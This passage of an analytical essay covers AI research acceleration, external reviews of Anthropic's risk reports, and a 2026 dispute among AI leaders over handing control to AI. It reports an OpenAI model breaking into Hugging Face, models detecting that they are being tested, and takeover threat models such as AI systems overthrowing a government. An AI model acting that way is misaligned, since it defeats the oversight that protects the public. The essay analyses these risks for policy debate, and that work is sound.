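Thomas Kwa, of METR, has tried to work out what the eightfold figure implies. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that every piece of research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Even instantaneous coding would then only double the time they had for other work, so they would complete at most twice as much research and need at most twice as much code. Since they produced eight times as much code, either the proportions aren't fixed or much of the extra code adds little. Some of Kwa's colleagues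 disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, which is a sign of how hard it is to infer research progress from lines of code.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In October, METR researchers reviewed a different part of a newer report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

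So the reassurance lasts only as long as the models' abilities remain limited, because the reviewers doubted that a problem would be detected. The review was also limited because it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and the company had the right to veto publication, although it removed nothing.

A third review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published in November and drew on much more non-public data. It agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the evidence showed that the company had crossed its threshold of "dramatic acceleration". Days later, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, hadn't crossed the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz objected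 strongly in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, arguing that such confidence was incompatible with METR's estimate.

In this case a company had written down a threshold in advance, and outside experts had seen internal data, yet they couldn't agree on whether the threshold had been crossed. METR estimated that progress was running at about 1.9 times its earlier pace, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The speed of research at one company should be far easier to measure than humanity's influence.

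People also noticed the acceleration late. In the spring of 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* said that one might be starting but that it was too early to tell. METR later dated the faster pace from October 2025, so Todd was probably writing about half a year into it. METR published its estimate more than a year after the faster pace began, and the trend became clear only when METR included models that Anthropic hadn't released.

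According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, wants the government to receive regular reports on how much of the relevant research loops companies have automated. A loop is a cycle of having an idea, writing the code, running the experiment and using the result to choose the next idea. Regular reports from every leading company could show whether a person is still involved between one AI system's proposal and the training of the next system. They couldn't show whether that person understands the proposal, and a company could add a human signature to each cycle just to look careful.

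Someone inside the company might be able to tell that the threshold had been crossed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, because a company may run a dangerous model internally long before it gives testers the finished version. A model may also detect that it is being tested. But the evaluators' reports would be of little use without someone competent to read them. The obvious American candidate, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and has stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported in November.

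### Has it already begun?

Some people think it is too late for a warning. In 2026, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Gardels draws on an interview with Stuart Russell and takes this break-in as a sign that the transition has started.

Russell's wording is more careful than the headline's. He describes a "loss-of-control transition", after which people no longer have a say in what happens, and says such transitions aren't sharp. He also describes an earlier transition, when the time left before people lose control becomes shorter than the time they need to solve the control problem. Most of the people he talks to believe this earlier transition has already happened.

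This earlier transition is a kind of point of no return, but people could cross back over it. Suppose loss of control is four years away and a solution is six years away. If governments agreed to halve the speed of AI development, loss of control would be eight years away, and there would again be enough time, provided that safety research didn't slow down as well. To know whether they have crossed the transition, people need to estimate both dates, and nobody can estimate either very well. Someone who says "we have already passed it" may mean only that they are pessimistic about alignment research.

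The Hugging Face incident is poor evidence that people have no say in what happens, because by Stix and colleagues' measures it was fairly severe but didn't persist. It is better evidence of what an attempted takeover might look like. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that a takeover attempt would follow nearly the same course, except that the AI agents would treat humans as obstacles to overcome and aim to take over completely. He thinks an out-of-control group of AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. He also wants people to slow down now, which would make little sense if he thought they had lost all influence.

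Russell's contacts, Christiano and the people arguing about Anthropic's threshold are all well informed, but they are mostly disagreeing about different events: a race between danger and safety research, an attempted takeover, and an increase in the speed of research at a company. Their disagreement is not evidence against a threshold. In the simple model, an observer at r = −0.38 would see influence at 0.63 and might reasonably think that things were getting somewhat worse but under control.

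### What it would take to go back

People who call a change irreversible may mean that the rules forbid going back, that nobody is able to, or that it would cost too much. A hospital that wants its pharmacists to set doses again could face any one of these obstacles without the others.

*Legal* reversibility depends on whether people may change the rule, and who has to agree. A hospital board can repeal its own policy in an evening. Even a constitutional amendment can be repealed, as the United States did in 1933 with its 1919 ban on alcohol. That repeal worked because the people who wanted it could still elect those who would vote on it. If AI systems held enough votes to block a repeal, the procedure would still exist, but people couldn't complete it by themselves.

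*Technical* reversibility depends on whether people can still do the work, or can remove the system that does it. The board's new policy will achieve nothing for years if there are no pharmacists to hire and nobody left to train them. A company that has let anyone download a model can delete its own copy but can't recall the others. A hospital can still stop using that model, so it might get its own decisions back even if the model remains available to everyone else.

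*Economic* reversibility depends on how much going back would cost and who would pay. Suppose it would cost the hospital 2 per cent of its budget in the first year, and 30 per cent after a decade of closing departments and selling equipment. Going back doesn't become impossible on any particular date in between, and a board that refused to pay 5 per cent in an ordinary year might pay 30 per cent after a disaster.

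The remedies also differ. A sunset clause, which makes a rule expire unless it is renewed, keeps a decision legally reversible but doesn't preserve anyone's skills. Regular practice preserves skills but won't help a hospital that can't afford the staff. A reserve fund could pay for staff, but only if there are people to hire. Asking how long it would take and how much it would cost to return decisions to humans, and who could refuse, would be more informative than asking whether the change is reversible.

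Companies could also require stronger evidence where going back is impossible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats from AI systems it uses internally, and concludes that catastrophic harm from both is likely to be mitigated. This distinction makes sense because a one-in-a-hundred chance of an outage may be acceptable when the same chance of a permanent loss is not.

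Competition can also make it harder to go back. A country that returned military decisions to people, for example, would want proof that its rivals had done the same. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a similar problem under a nuclear treaty that banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked identical from the outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI, so an inspector could confirm that an officer signs every order but not that the officer would ever refuse to sign one.

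## Is a handover unavoidable, and should anyone want one?

Competition would make it hard for a country to take military decisions back from machines. Dean Ball thinks it could also make companies give up their own decisions in the first place. Ball helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), and now leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team. In a lecture at Harvard on 22 October 2026 he attacked what he calls the "silent consensus", the assumption that advanced AI will end human primacy. People in the industry mostly leave this unsaid, he writes in *The Silent Consensus*, the version of the lecture that OpenAI published. His argument runs roughly as follows:

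1. AI systems become able to do almost everything a company does, including research, negotiating contracts and deciding how to invest.
2. They do it better than people, even people who use AI.
3. Human involvement then only slows the company down, so its owners and managers have a powerful incentive to let go.
4. If this happens throughout the world economy, people lose their primacy in it.
5. Markets may then come to serve machines as much as people, and people increasingly lose political power too.

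Ball describes this outcome in order to oppose it, and he doesn't claim to know what would follow. People might benefit tremendously if the machines cared about them, a few people might hold extraordinary power, or nobody might have any power at all.

An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" offers some evidence for the argument in a post quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. He says that organisations that bet on AI and a future of machines have been the most likely to succeed for the last few decades or more, and that they end up giving more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goal. This is true of many companies, but their owners remained in charge while they succeeded, so their success is little evidence of whether owners would keep betting on AI if it meant losing control.

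### Three premises

Ball's argument works only if people have no lasting advantage over machines, no law makes companies keep people involved, and companies and countries can't agree to keep them involved.

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, doubts the first of these. He said at the Dreamforce conference that people don't care much what a machine does but are obsessed with one another, so "we will stay in an extremely human-centric world, no matter what technology does" (reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ‘the world is right to be afraid’*). He is probably right about singers and footballers. But hardly anyone buying a car cares who negotiated the price of the steel, and people could remain obsessed with one another even if machines ran the economy.

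Human involvement can also be useful to a company even when the machine decides better. Suppose a human review costs £50 per decision in pay and delay. The AI system gets 1 decision in 100 wrong, each mistake costs the company £20,000, and the reviewer catches half of the mistakes. The review saves £100 per decision on average (0.01 × 0.5 × £20,000), which is more than it costs. If a better system gets only 1 in 1,000 wrong, the saving falls to £10 and the company drops the reviewer. But if each mistake also does £180,000 of damage to other people, and the courts start making the company pay for it, the saving rises back to £100 and the company has a reason to rehire the reviewer.

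The first premise therefore depends partly on the second. A law can make human involvement profitable or compulsory, which slows every company equally. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would go much further. According to Common Dreams, it would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules existed. The bill is not yet law, so the premise is true for now, but competition between companies does not guarantee that it will stay true.

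The harder problem is that a law stops at the border. Whether two countries could agree to keep people in charge depends on what each would gain by letting go alone. These scores are invented, and higher is better for the country choosing:

| What one country does | The other keeps people in charge | The other lets go |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps people in charge | 3 | 0 |
| Lets go, and its machines stay obedient | 4 | 1 |
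| Lets go, and its machines may not stay obedient | 2 | 1 |

If the machines stay obedient, handing over control scores higher whatever the other country does. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and people usually have it in mind when they call the race unstoppable. If the machines might not stay obedient, a country does better to keep people in charge as long as the other does too. If the other country keeps people in charge with probability p, doing the same scores 3p on average and handing over control scores 2p + (1 − p), so keeping people in charge is better whenever p is more than one half. The countries would still need a way to check on each other, but keeping people in charge would no longer require them to act against their own interests.

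Ball seems to think the second case is closer to the truth. In September he asked whether he should envy another country for being faster to build machines it can't control either, and called for an end to the "race", according to Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026). That week Altman told his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down, possibly together with its rivals. President Trump dismissed the existential risk and said his priority was to stay ahead of China. A leader who doesn't believe in the danger will think he is in the first case, so the two countries may fail to agree even if they are in the second.

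AI companies say they can't slow the race safely by themselves. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field. Anthropic said in June that it would like the world to have the option of a pause, but it feared that a slowdown "could leave everyone less safe" if it let the least cautious developers catch up (NDTV's *Humans May Lose Control As AI Starts Building Itself, Warns Anthropic*).

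Anthropic nevertheless slowed down a little on its own in November. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, and it paused general releases of new frontier models. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Meanwhile, Google had released four frontier models in about five weeks. So a company can slow down somewhat on its own, but keeping people in charge permanently would take much more than a six-week delay.

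Ball's campaign is in some tension with his earlier writing. In 2024 he argued that questions about where "we" are going with AI are misplaced, because "There is no 'we' who 'decides' questions such as these" (Alexander Hamilton Institute). He has also told 80,000 Hours that people lost control of technology 50,000 years ago, "depending on how spicy I want to be". If nobody decides, it is hard to see who could reject the silent consensus. But governments and companies make many smaller decisions, and Ball can consistently ask them to change course while denying that a single mind is in charge.

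Amodei (2026) similarly argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk from AI depends heavily on what developers and societies choose to do. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a set chance of disaster. Whether a handover happens seems to depend on choices too. Competition makes one likely if governments do nothing, but a technological determinist who calls it unavoidable still has to explain why governments would do nothing.

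### Ball's alternative

Ball's essay is clearer about what he opposes than about what he would do instead. *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile review of the lecture in the student magazine The Harvard Salient, reports his proposals. According to the review, people should stop building the kinds of AI system that could cause the worst problems. They would need to regulate data more, set clearer limits on the power of AI systems, and give up some "foundational liberal tenets" by restricting information about AI to a trusted few. They might even nationalise the industry. Ball prefers agreements and incentives to direct regulation because he fears that a crackdown would drive development underground, as in the war on drugs.

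He wants AI to increase people's knowledge so that they can ask "new and bolder questions". In his view, AI systems might join the human conversation, but it would remain a human one because people built civilisation. He calls this "human chauvinism". The justification is a bit odd, since most people alive today built very little of civilisation. A better reason to give them a say is that they have to live with what the decision-makers do.

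The reviewer mainly objects that Ball leaves out virtue, without which more knowledge won't make people care about humanity. The reviewer also objects that the plan concentrates power. A few companies, presumably including OpenAI, would hold a monopoly and take public money in return for behaving well. Other humans would control ordinary people instead of machines doing so, and the reviewer doubts that this would leave ordinary people much freer.

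This is a serious objection, and Ball has made similar ones. In June he warned that putting AI oversight inside the intelligence agencies could restrict access to frontier models and threaten civil liberties (Richmond, 2026, *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI*). He also told Wiblin that he worries about "power imbalances" if AI companies become worth $50 trillion each. His team's stated purpose is to work out how to restructure a free society so that it preserves individual rights and agency (Ball, 2026, *Introducing Intelligence Age*). So he probably doesn't want the monopoly the reviewer describes. But if only a trusted few may know how to build the most powerful systems, somebody has to choose those people, and they will have a large advantage over everyone else.

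The objection is weaker against a rule that stops everyone. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, for instance, no American company could lawfully have a superintelligence, so none could use one to dominate the others. The government enforcing the ban would gain some power, but far less than a government that owned the only superintelligence.

### The dispute of November 2026

A month after Ball's lecture, several of the industry's leaders were arguing about handover in public. Earlier in November, Altman had said, "I want people to have the agency over the future," according to NDTV Profit. He also said that asking people to give up all control and voice in the future in exchange for a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch" (The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*). Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that he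 and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, strongly disagree with the idea of a gradual handover. Altman said that to prevent one, companies would have to take account of competitive pressure and of both accidental and intentional transfers of control.

On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published a post on X. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had just announced a proof of the 1859 Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on with Claude. Wang concluded that AI systems were now intelligent enough to surpass people in every field and lacked only know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control over unconstrained recursive self-improvement, or over a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as concluding,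 "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI."

Wang also called it lazy to think that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only question is how to make it safe. In a follow-up the next day, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he wrote that "this path is not inevitable". He pointed out that Meta had delayed the launch of its Muse model for months, and said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted every company to use the vast majority of its computing power to serve customers rather than for recursive self-improvement. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with the main point of Wang's first post but noted that Wang hadn't said Meta would slow down or stop, or that governments should force it to.

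Citing unnamed sources, Axios reported on Wednesday 25 November that some Anthropic employees associated with Amodei had reached a consensus that humans will and should safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. This wording follows the summary in Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. Rivals worried privately that such talk was increasing the political backlash against AI. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had consistently supported human oversight and that the company trained Claude not to undermine it.

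Amodei answered on X the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to "surrender human free will" to AI systems. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Even if they were right, he argued, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, and he thinks this argument applies "word for word" to government by AI. He accused some unnamed chief executives of repeating slogans about human agency without changing their products.

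Amodei's denial makes his own opinion clear, but the Axios report was partly about what his employees think. The newsletter Obsolete quotes an old internal slide in which Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, asked what the company's vision for a better world was and added in brackets "utopia ruled by god in a box". He could have been sincere or joking with colleagues, so the slide is weak evidence of what the company wants in 2026, although it does show that someone there had thought about the idea.

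Critics also quoted Amodei's earlier remarks against him. Where lives or safety are at stake, he said in a February interview with *The New York Times*, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would "be the leaders" and would order humans or other AI systems around. *The Straits Times* points out that his post addressed neither remark. The first fits what he says about handing over particular tasks, if he meant something like driving or surgery. The second is harder to reconcile with his position, although he was predicting this, not recommending it. An AI system that runs a project may also give its staff orders without governing anyone outside work.

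Altman has a similar problem. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them". But in 2017 he wrote that humans could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it (The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*). A successful merger might preserve human agency, but a voter who knew only his 2026 statement probably wouldn't guess that he once recommended one.

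All these people have money at stake. Anthropic went public about a week before Amodei's post. OpenAI was preparing its own offering, which Fortune (2026) reported in September might value the company at more than $1 trillion. Both OpenAI and Meta could gain if customers and politicians associated the idea of a handover with Anthropic. Ball works for OpenAI, although he publishes his essays as his own views. When Anthropic called in June for the option of a pause, the AI researcher Gary Marcus called this "cost-free" rhetoric ahead of a share offering. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, complained that Anthropic warned of disaster and then raced ahead anyway (Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*). A market leader would also benefit if its competitors stopped trying to catch up.

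These interests are a good reason to give more weight to the companies' actions than to their writing. Delaying a model costs money, so the delays at Anthropic and Meta are better evidence of sincerity than either man's posts. They are not conclusive, because a company may also delay a model that isn't ready.

### Governing people and completing tasks

Amodei's main defence is to distinguish between governing people and completing tasks. He opposes letting AI govern people at all, but thinks letting it complete tasks is often desirable. His view of tasks is still "mixed", because automation may destroy jobs too quickly and people may not be able to trust AI systems that do alignment research. People may also want to keep doing some things themselves.

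The distinction works well for driving a car but less well against Ball's argument, in which nobody ever asks a machine to govern. Each company automates one task after another for ordinary commercial reasons, and the combined effect is that people lose their primacy. Rejecting government by AI as firmly as Amodei does would not necessarily prevent this.

Building the next generation of AI is an even clearer problem for the distinction, because it is a task, but whoever does it may determine who has power afterwards. Amodei partly accepts this. He wrote on 25 November that "we may want limits" on recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding. Five days later he was firmer, calling full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to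 do".

Amodei also proposed delaying the use of new models to build their successors, and he compares the delay to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic now bars any new model that advances the frontier from working on future models for its first 14 days, except on safety. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, so that people could study the new model before it helped to build the next one.

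The comparison is quite good, because a wait slows a fast process much more than a slow one. Suppose AI systems could build a better successor every 30 days. Adding 90 days to each generation would cut the pace from about twelve generations a year to three. If a generation took a year anyway, the same wait would slow progress by only about a fifth. The real effect would be smaller in both cases, since older models could keep working during the wait. A waiting period also doesn't limit how much better each generation is, so a single large improvement could still surprise people.

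Anthropic has continued to automate its own research. Its *When AI builds itself* says that the company is "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves", and that full recursive self-improvement is "not inevitable". Its share-offering documents say that each version of Claude directly accelerates work on the next. Amodei can reply that people still supervise the work, but the Straits Times notes that he didn't say in his denial where he would draw the line.

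### Do they mean the same thing by "handover"?

Amodei says the leading companies don't differ much on which tasks to automate. If he is right, much of the disagreement may be about the word "handover".

| Speaker | What he rejects | What he seems willing to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | An economy in which owners and managers have let go | AI that expands human knowledge |
| Altman | A gradual transfer of control, whether or not anyone intends it | AI tools that make people more capable |
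| Wang | Unconstrained self-improvement, and a society that AI runs | AI that contributes more than people do in nearly every field |
| Amodei | Government by AI, and AI that builds its successors unsupervised | AI that completes whole tasks, such as designing a drug |

These positions do not contradict each other. All four men could oppose an AI president and support driverless cars. They might disagree about a company with no human managers, which is Ball's central example, but none of the others has said whether he would forbid one. Altman and Amodei both say they oppose a handover, but Altman rules out more, because he includes accidental transfers of control and Amodei's denial is mostly about deliberate ones.

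*Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, in Hindustan Times, reports that some people who fear AI see the handover as the day recursive self-improvement begins. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, sees a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its own successor without human involvement. If the handover is defined this way, a company could start one inside its own data centre while humans still ran every government. The article adds that such a system would probably face speed limits at first. Even then, people need not lose control as soon as the process starts.

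The label "handoverism" is confusing because people use it both for expecting a handover and for wanting one. Ball told Axios that the silent consensus is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, but that they "don't always think it's good". Calling them all handoverists would group people who dread a handover with people working towards one.

### The case for ceding some decisions

Obsolete argues strongly against a handover but fairly explains why someone might want one. If robot surgeons were clearly better than human ones, it might become unethical to let a person operate. The same could happen in one field after another, until it seemed reckless to leave people in charge.

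This argument is convincing for surgery because patients mostly agree on what they want and can usually tell whether they got it. But voters disagree about what a government should aim for. A machine might be much better at predicting the effects of a tax, but there is no neutral way to say it is better at deciding who should pay.

A different argument is that machines could enforce agreements that governments can't. Two countries in an arms race might both want to stop, but each fears that the other will cheat. If they gave an AI system the authority to inspect both sides and stop any violation, each could disarm without having to trust the other. Such an agreement protects people best if nobody can cancel it, because a country that could withdraw overnight could also prepare a surprise attack. But if neither country could ever withdraw, they would have no remedy for a flaw in the system.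 Requiring a year's notice to withdraw might be a reasonable compromise, and the countries could limit the system's authority to the weapons in question.

People might also be in so much danger from one another that handing power to a risky machine would be safer. This is roughly the view of those who would do so to escape a race between America and China. But this argument is weaker if the race itself left both countries with systems they couldn't trust.

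### The case against

Amodei's comparison with autocracy is a strong objection to an AI government that seizes power or that nobody can remove, but a weaker one to delegation that voters choose and can take back. An elected parliament that let an AI system set interest rates and reviewed the arrangement every year would lose very little legitimacy. Amodei also says people should *never* trade self-determination for security, but democracies have accepted some restrictions on it in wartime and later removed them.

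Others start from different ideas of what gives people the right to rule. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, told Axios that God gave humanity dominion over the earth, while Ball appeals to human history. An atheist can't accept Moore's reason, and neither reason explains why people shouldn't use their authority to appoint a machine to rule.

The worry about mistakes that nobody can correct is harder to answer. Suppose a country faces ten major decisions. People get four of them wrong but correct each mistake within five years. A machine that nobody can overrule has only a 10 per cent chance of getting each decision wrong, but its mistakes are permanent. The machine would make one mistake on average, but the chance of at least one permanent mistake would be about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Most people would sensibly prefer the worse decision-maker whose mistakes they could undo.

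The answer changes if human mistakes are permanent too. If people had a 15 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war at each of the ten decisions, the chance of war over all ten would be about 80 per cent, and the machine would look better. The case for handing decisions to machines is therefore strongest in a severe arms race, where people may not survive their own mistakes. It is weak in ordinary politics, because the next government can repeal a bad law.

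### "The Plan is No Plan"

Mowshowitz thinks that almost everyone at the AI companies dislikes the idea of a handover but that none of them has a workable alternative. The alternatives he has seen are either worse than a handover or too unstable to last. The only plan he knows of that avoids both problems is not to build superintelligent AI. He says the companies have no plan and instead talk about doing something democratic, hoping to work out the details later with help from wiser AI systems.

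Mowshowitz reports that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, denies sharing the silent consensus and disavows it. This is some evidence against the claim that everyone at Anthropic shares it, but Leike's denial doesn't provide a plan.

Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, comes closer to having one. He thinks people should keep control of AI systems by using other AI systems to monitor them. Aligned systems would have to stay ahead of misaligned ones and use that lead to keep them too weak to endanger the world. By Mowshowitz's account, Barak says this will fail on the present path because it requires a cap on the rate of progress. He doesn't know a good way to set or enforce the cap.

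The charge is fair to Wang, who asks for "meaningfully different actions" without saying what they are. It seems a little harsh on Barak, who knows which part of his plan is missing. Amodei's waiting period is one attempt to supply that part, but it would need a regulator that people could trust, and an American law wouldn't bind a Chinese company. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the large companies to write the rules in their own favour.

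Fithian's simpler alternative is to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate with China to make the halt international, so that people can adapt to the AI they already have. Supporters of AI reply that this would delay cures for diseases and might let China develop more advanced AI first. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety company, says that China is also worried about the danger, and that people shouldn't give up on an international agreement before trying to negotiate one. An agreement may fail, but the companies' current plans also depend on cooperation that doesn't exist yet.

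### Nobody asked the public

Obsolete objects that the dispute starts too late. If Amodei wants legitimate democratic processes to govern AI, those processes should first decide whether to build machines that could replace people at all, and no public has voted on that. Anthropic once helped consult about a thousand Americans on the principles that guide Claude, but the company decided what to ask and what to do with the answers. Obsolete compares the consultation to market research and suggests a citizens' assembly or a referendum on whether to allow recursive self-improvement.

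One reply is that elected governments can forbid superintelligence and have so far chosen not to. That gives the companies legal permission but not much of a mandate, since most voters have never had the chance to choose a candidate on this question. Another reply is that voters don't usually approve new technologies, such as the car, in advance. This reply is weaker because the car's inventors didn't warn that it might kill everyone.

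Obsolete also confidently predicts that no public would vote to build such machines. The result of a vote might depend on the wording, because a proposal to replace human labour would probably do much worse than one to cure cancer, even though both describe what the companies hope to build.

In a September interview with CBS, Amodei said he might accept "some kind of joint governance" of Anthropic's technology by a combination of democratically elected governments, but that setting it up "would be the work of years". He has also written that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as next year. If he is right about both, a company could build such AI years before joint governance is in place.
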